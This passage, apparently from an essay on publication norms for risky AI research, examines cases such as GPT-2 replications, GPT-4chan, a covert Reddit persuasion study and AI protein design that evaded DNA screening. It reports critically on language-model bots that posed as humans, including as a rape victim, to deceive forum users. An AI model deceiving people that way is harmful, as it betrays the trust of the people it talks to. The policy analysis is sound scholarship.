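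Their conclusion also depends heavily on the kind of AI. They concentrated on text and voices because those were the current examples in 2019. The old practice suits an AI system that finds flaws in programs much better, because such a system is a computer security tool. A lab could use it to find flaws and report them to vendors before releasing the system. A forum would do well to ask who could fix the problem each model creates, because the answer would be very different for a system that finds flaws than for one that clones voices.

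Whom to invite depends partly on who would have to put a defence in place. Coordinated disclosure works without a forum because every software flaw has a vendor. Where a few organisations can protect everyone, for example by changing how a large website checks accounts, a meeting can bring them together and give them a deadline. Where millions of people would have to change their behaviour, giving experts a few weeks' notice would achieve little, and the case for discussing the research before anyone starts it is stronger.

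Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the argument, common since GPT-2, that a lab may as well publish because another one soon will. They wanted each researcher to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This keeps labs from using each other as an excuse to publish. But a lab that follows the rule alone may lose the credit for a discovery and delay its spread by only a few weeks. The rule makes more sense for researchers who can find out what other labs will do.

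## Whether meetings have headed off public controversies

Advocates of regular meetings expect that discussing a risky result privately before it becomes public can settle much of what would otherwise become a fight online. The GPT-2 release is weak evidence against this, because OpenAI had shown drafts of its announcement to several outside specialists and the fight broke out anyway. Five later cases are a better test because the people involved have said, at least roughly, whom they consulted and what they did next.

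### Connor Leahy's change of mind

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used computing time from Google that he valued at $43,000. He told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI as a big organisation hoarding information, and that the mystery around GPT-2 made copying it more attractive.

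Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his post. The next day he talked for about an hour with Jack Clark and two of the researchers who built GPT-2. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, including how Russia had spread disinformation while annexing Crimea. Leahy came away more worried but still inclined to release the model.

He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies how to build very powerful AI safely. Shlegeris conceded that releasing this model would do little direct harm, but argued that the staged release mattered as an early attempt to make caution normal before anyone built something more dangerous. This persuaded Leahy at once, because he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break the new norm. Leahy (2019) announced on 13 June that he would keep the model private.

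Leahy explained within days why he had changed his mind, so his case is good evidence that a private conversation can change a release. It is much weaker evidence that private conversations prevent public disputes, because his announcement had already spread well beyond AI researchers, to cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish website for mothers. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of the fake-news model Grover, had shared the announcement as a sign that OpenAI's policy was failing.

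The public post also led to the private talk. Shlegeris has confirmed that he would not have spoken to Leahy without it, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong discussion named after Leahy's own post. One participant thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI first and given it a few days to reply. This would have been more polite, but Clark's arguments alone had not convinced Leahy.

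Leahy's copy was also weaker than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published, so withholding it protected nobody. A sceptic on LessWrong suggested that he had found a dignified way out of an embarrassing failure. That may be part of the explanation, but his first post had asked for counterarguments, and he had answered many of his critics.

### The copies that did come out

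In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model roughly as good as the full GPT-2. They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply, and they never spoke to OpenAI's policy staff. So nobody tried to persuade them with the arguments that had worked on Leahy. Those arguments might well have failed, because the students wanted to show that the model was too easy to copy for a staged release to work. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate.

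Google's research cloud team, which supplied the students' computing, knew about the project. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the team was happy to help but asked the students to release the model quietly, because it did not want another story like Leahy's. Leahy, the Grover team and Salesforce also trained their models on Google's hardware, and Gokaslan thought Google wanted the research to advertise its chips. At a meeting about copies of GPT-2, the people who allocated computing time would have been at least as important as the researchers.

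Salesforce released its language model CTRL in September 2019. It was slightly larger than GPT-2, with 1.63 billion parameters, and was designed to let users steer the text, for example by asking for the style of a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, *CTRL*, 2019). Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be of much use to propagandists, so in this respect CTRL was the more worrying model.

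Salesforce consulted more widely than the students had. It took advice from the Partnership on AI and from outside members of its Ethical Use Advisory Council, according to Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*. Salesforce also said, on the page that hosts the code, that it had considered a preview of the Partnership's project on publication norms. The company did not contact OpenAI's policy team, although OpenAI was still holding back its own largest model.

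The consultation had no obvious effect. Salesforce asked users not to promote violence or destroy the environment with the software, admitted that this request had no legal force, and gave an email address where they could report how they were using it. But anyone could download the full-size model. Salesforce's answers to the Partnership's questions are confidential, so the discussion may have had effects that outsiders can't see.

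There seems to have been no public fight over CTRL on the scale of the one in February. This is weak evidence that the consultation helped, since machine learning researchers expect full releases and rarely protest against them. OpenAI and Salesforce both consulted outsiders, but OpenAI held its model back and faced an uproar, while Salesforce published everything and apparently faced none. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that departing from openness provokes researchers more than failing to consult does.

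Several companies also held models back in 2019 without any known meeting. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought that OpenAI overstated the danger of fake news but followed its release schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. NVIDIA published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but withheld the weights. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA did so to avoid bad publicity, and that OpenAI had changed the incentives for everyone by publicizing the risks. If so, the public controversy produced some of the restraint that advocates of meetings hope for.

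One workshop slightly influenced how Grover was released. Zellers had heard that some participants at a recent language-processing workshop considered models like his dangerous, and other researchers he had spoken to agreed. Although he wasn't worried himself, he did not post the largest Grover model online, partly to avoid upsetting people, and instead gave it to researchers who emailed him. He published it in September, saying that similar models were by then available.

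### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a language model he had trained on a notoriously racist board of the anonymous site 4chan. Bots running the model had posted more than 30,000 messages on the board over a few days without telling users they were bots. Kilcher also let anyone download the model, which he called GPT-4chan, from Hugging Face.

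Before releasing the model, Kilcher consulted Hugging Face, which could have delayed it. Andrey Kurenkov's long account in The Gradient (2022) quotes an employee who said that the company had no feature ready for restricting access and, looking back, should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. The consultation apparently didn't cover the bots that posted on 4chan, the part of the project that most angered people. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the company would probably have tried to discourage Kilcher from posting there if he had asked, Fortune (2022) reported.

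The argument on Twitter that followed was as bad as advocates of meetings could have predicted. Kilcher demanded a concrete example of harm, and his critics found the demand absurd so soon after the release. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher who had been among the first to object, received transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned. But the argument also led Hugging Face to hurriedly restrict access to the model and soon remove it. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere.

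On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, who had proposed Stanford's review board a month earlier, circulated a statement condemning what Kilcher had done. Liang and Reich (2022) accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as detecting it, but objected to his use of the model to post deceptively. They also wrote, three years after the first meetings on the subject, that the AI community lacked "community norms" for developing and deploying such models responsibly.

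By 5 July, 360 people had signed the statement on GPT-4chan. They included Miles Brundage and Colin Raffel, who had both sat on the 2020 NeurIPS panel on responsible publication, and Iason Gabriel, who had run that year's ethics review. Earlier meetings may have made it easier for them to agree quickly on a public position. However, people who attend such meetings are unlikely to release a hate-speech bot as a prank. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticised the statement as "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" against a single independent researcher.

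A standing forum would probably not have prevented this dispute. Kurenkov read the text messages on Kilcher's public chat server and found that Kilcher had partly expected AI ethics researchers to react badly, and that nobody there had discussed possible harms. Kurenkov later signed the statement, so he was not neutral, but anyone could join the server and check. A researcher who expects a controversy to bring his video more viewers has little reason to visit a forum meant to prevent one. Hugging Face would have had more use for one, because its staff had to decide quickly and could have asked how others had handled risky releases.

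### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich spent four months testing whether AI could change people's opinions on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it. According to The Decoder, the AI wrote 1,783 comments. Some came from accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter. The forum has 3.8 million members, and its rules forbid undisclosed AI comments.

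The researchers had consulted their faculty's ethics committee. A university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had warned them the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. The spokesperson said the committee's decisions were not legally binding. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the committee advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules, but they broke them, arguing that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

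The researchers who ran an experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit did not ask the forum's moderators beforehand. One moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that the moderators were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part. The moderators would almost certainly have refused this experiment, and the researchers would then have had to change the design or run it elsewhere.

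After learning of the experiment, the moderators exchanged messages with the researchers for more than a month without reaching an agreement. The moderators went public in late April 2025. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would no longer trust that they were arguing with people.

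The university at first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended publication, telling the moderators that suppressing the study would be disproportionate because its insights were important and its risks minimal. Publicity changed this within days. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", as Engadget reported in *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter ethical review. In *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university told Research Live that the researchers had decided "of their own accord", although the legal threat must have made the decision easier.

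In this case public criticism succeeded where private discussion failed, the opposite of what supporters of meetings would predict. But the private discussion came too late, after the experiment was over and the people it had deceived could no longer refuse to take part. The complaint was also more about how the researchers had treated people than about what others might do with the results. A panel that considered only misuse might have approved the paper, since the paper could warn websites about covert persuasion.

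Researchers can study covert persuasion without entering somebody else's community. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different uses of chatbots. One group used a chatbot built for the study that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The setting differs from r/changemyview, where people ask for counterarguments, but the Zurich team might have heard of safer designs if it had discussed its plans with other persuasion researchers first.

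### Protein design and DNA screening

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann prepared a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity at the University of Washington. Companies that make DNA to order check their orders for dangerous sequences, and the case study showed that AI protein-design tools could defeat these checks. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz lists an internal report on the work dated 27 October.

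Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, came to the workshop with the paper in his hand and told the researchers they probably didn't want to distribute it. Horvitz recalled the exchange in an interview for The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The researchers then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and officials to improve the screening. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz says they modelled this on coordinated disclosure in computer security.

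They also had to decide whom to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. Microsoft's security executives advised them on handling an undisclosed flaw. The defenders were a small number of companies that the researchers could name, so the researchers did not face the Partnership on AI's problem of finding the right people to warn.

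Publication took longer. The researchers consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could check and extend the work, while others wanted more withheld. The journal Science rejected the first manuscript because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study.

The solution was a system of managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the data and code in tiers according to how dangerous they could be. Researchers who want them must give their identity, affiliation and purpose to a committee of biosecurity experts, and sign an agreement if the committee approves. Under the rules, IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has passed, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS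 an endowment to run the scheme permanently. In 2012 a plan to share details of the bird flu papers selectively had stalled because nobody was ready to run it.

Science published the paper on 2 October 2025, nearly two years after the workshop. The public first heard of the flaw and the fix together, as in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Scientists outside the project told The Tech that the work was valuable. Jake Beal, one of the researchers, said he was most worried that people would overreact and try to shut everything down, which doesn't seem to have happened.

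This case is the best evidence that a meeting can change what researchers do before the public knows about a risk. The main accounts come from Microsoft and the participants, who have reason to be proud of how they handled it. But the details are specific, and the long delay would be hard to explain if the researchers had planned from the start just to publish the case study. The workshop was useful because an official with relevant knowledge read the paper and objected in time, and the researchers were willing to listen.

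The approach depends on someone being able to fix the problem. In *Why I attack*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini writes that the easier a flaw is to patch, the more time its finder should give the system's owners. If nobody can patch it, he favours going public immediately, since a private warning would help no one. Shevlane and Dafoe took almost the opposite view on AI, and were most cautious about publishing tools whose effects society cannot easily repair. Much of the difference may come from their examples. Carlini is writing about flaws in systems that people already use and might stop using once they know, whereas a tool for faking voices endangers people who have to answer their phones.

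Success with DNA screening therefore tells us little about cases like GPT-2, where nobody could install a fix.

### How long a case would wait

Some of these cases moved too fast for any annual event. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, attended the dinner on publication norms in early March, and released the full model on 5 November. A workshop at the next NeurIPS, in December, would have met almost ten months after the announcement and a month after the full release. The dinner took only about three weeks to arrange.

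GPT-2's timing was somewhat unlucky, because February comes soon after the December conference. If cases are equally likely to arise at any time of year, the wait for an annual meeting ranges from zero to 12 months and averages six. With three evenly spaced meetings a year, the longest wait is four months and the average is two.

Real conferences are not evenly spaced. In 2019 ICLR met in May, ICML in June and NeurIPS in December. If that pattern repeats each year, the gaps are one, six and five months. A case has a *g*/12 chance of arising in a gap of *g* months, and then waits *g*/2 months on average for the next conference. The overall average wait is therefore the sum of *g*²/24 over the gaps, which is (1 + 36 + 25)/24, or about 2.6 months.

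Workshop organisers must also apply to the conference, invite speakers and choose papers in advance, often months before the meeting. A case that arises after the programme is full may have to wait for the next meeting. If programmes closed three months before each meeting, the average wait would be three months longer on every schedule. The table also shows the chance that a meeting would have fallen in the 25 days between Leahy's announcement and his planned release if he had made the announcement on a random date.

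| Schedule | Average wait | Average wait if programmes close three months ahead | Chance of a meeting within 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meeting a year | 6 months | 9 months | 7% |
| Three, evenly spaced | 2 months | 5 months | 21% |
| Three, in May, June and December | 2.6 months | 5.6 months | 21% |

These figures may be too pessimistic, since organisers can make room for urgent subjects. The ICLR workshop where OpenAI's staff planned to discuss GPT-2 came less than three months after the announcement and before the two largest versions were out. Staged release helped because it left some decisions open for a later meeting to influence. A lab could also wait for the next meeting before announcing anything. With annual meetings, that would delay the announcement by six months on average, which few labs would accept if a competitor might publish first.

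The conversations that changed releases did not depend on regularly scheduled meetings. Leahy spoke to OpenAI the day after he announced his plan. McKelvey gave his advice at a scheduled event, but Horvitz and Wittmann had prepared their case study for that event. Regular workshops might be better at prompting people to look for such risks than at responding to an unexpected release. The Spiez conference did this in 2021, when its invitation led a drug company to examine its own model.

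### Successes that nobody sees

If a researcher describes a dangerous result at a dinner and then decides not to publish it, there is no paper to argue about, and most evidence that the meeting helped would be in the attendees' memories. Advocates of meetings can therefore fairly say that a list of famous disputes leaves out their best cases. The protein-design work is public only because the researchers eventually published it. If they had taken McKelvey's advice to mean that they should drop the subject, people outside the group might never have known that the workshop mattered.

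Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook, the three largest corporate labs by number of conference papers, had quietly decided not to release various models because of the risks. Facebook, for example, withheld a poker program that could have helped people cheat online. Microsoft's researchers withheld a small piece of code needed to run one of their chatbots, although people could easily find a substitute. Shevlane learned of some of these decisions from interviews. The companies may have talked to each other first, or they may have wanted to avoid the kind of bad publicity OpenAI had received.

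The same lack of records also hides failures. A lab may have published despite concerns raised at a meeting, without attracting attention. A group might also talk a researcher out of publishing something harmless and useful, which from outside would look the same as preventing a disaster. Advocates who credit meetings with unrecorded successes have to allow for these mistakes too.

There is also no comparison group, because the researchers who consulted widely differed in many other ways from those who didn't. Horvitz had a large company's money, years of interest in misuse and no obvious rival about to publish the same result. Kilcher had an audience that enjoyed provocation. With each other's advisers, Kilcher might still have released his bot and Horvitz might still have been careful. Their subjects also differed, since only Horvitz's problem had a fix.

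Even a well-designed study would need more cases than anyone could collect. Suppose 2% of risky papers cause a public dispute when their authors consult nobody, and consultation cuts this to 1%. These rates are invented, but most risky papers probably do pass without a public dispute. A study would need about 2,300 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would also be unlikely to let someone decide at random whether they may ask for advice.

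It is easier to find out whether a conversation changed one person's plans than whether it prevented a controversy. Leahy stated his plan publicly, described the conversations and then announced a different plan, so the sequence is clear even if his motives are debatable. A standing forum could privately record what each researcher intended before a discussion and what they did afterwards, then publish the record once the danger had passed. Salesforce's exchange with the Partnership on AI would have been a useful early entry.
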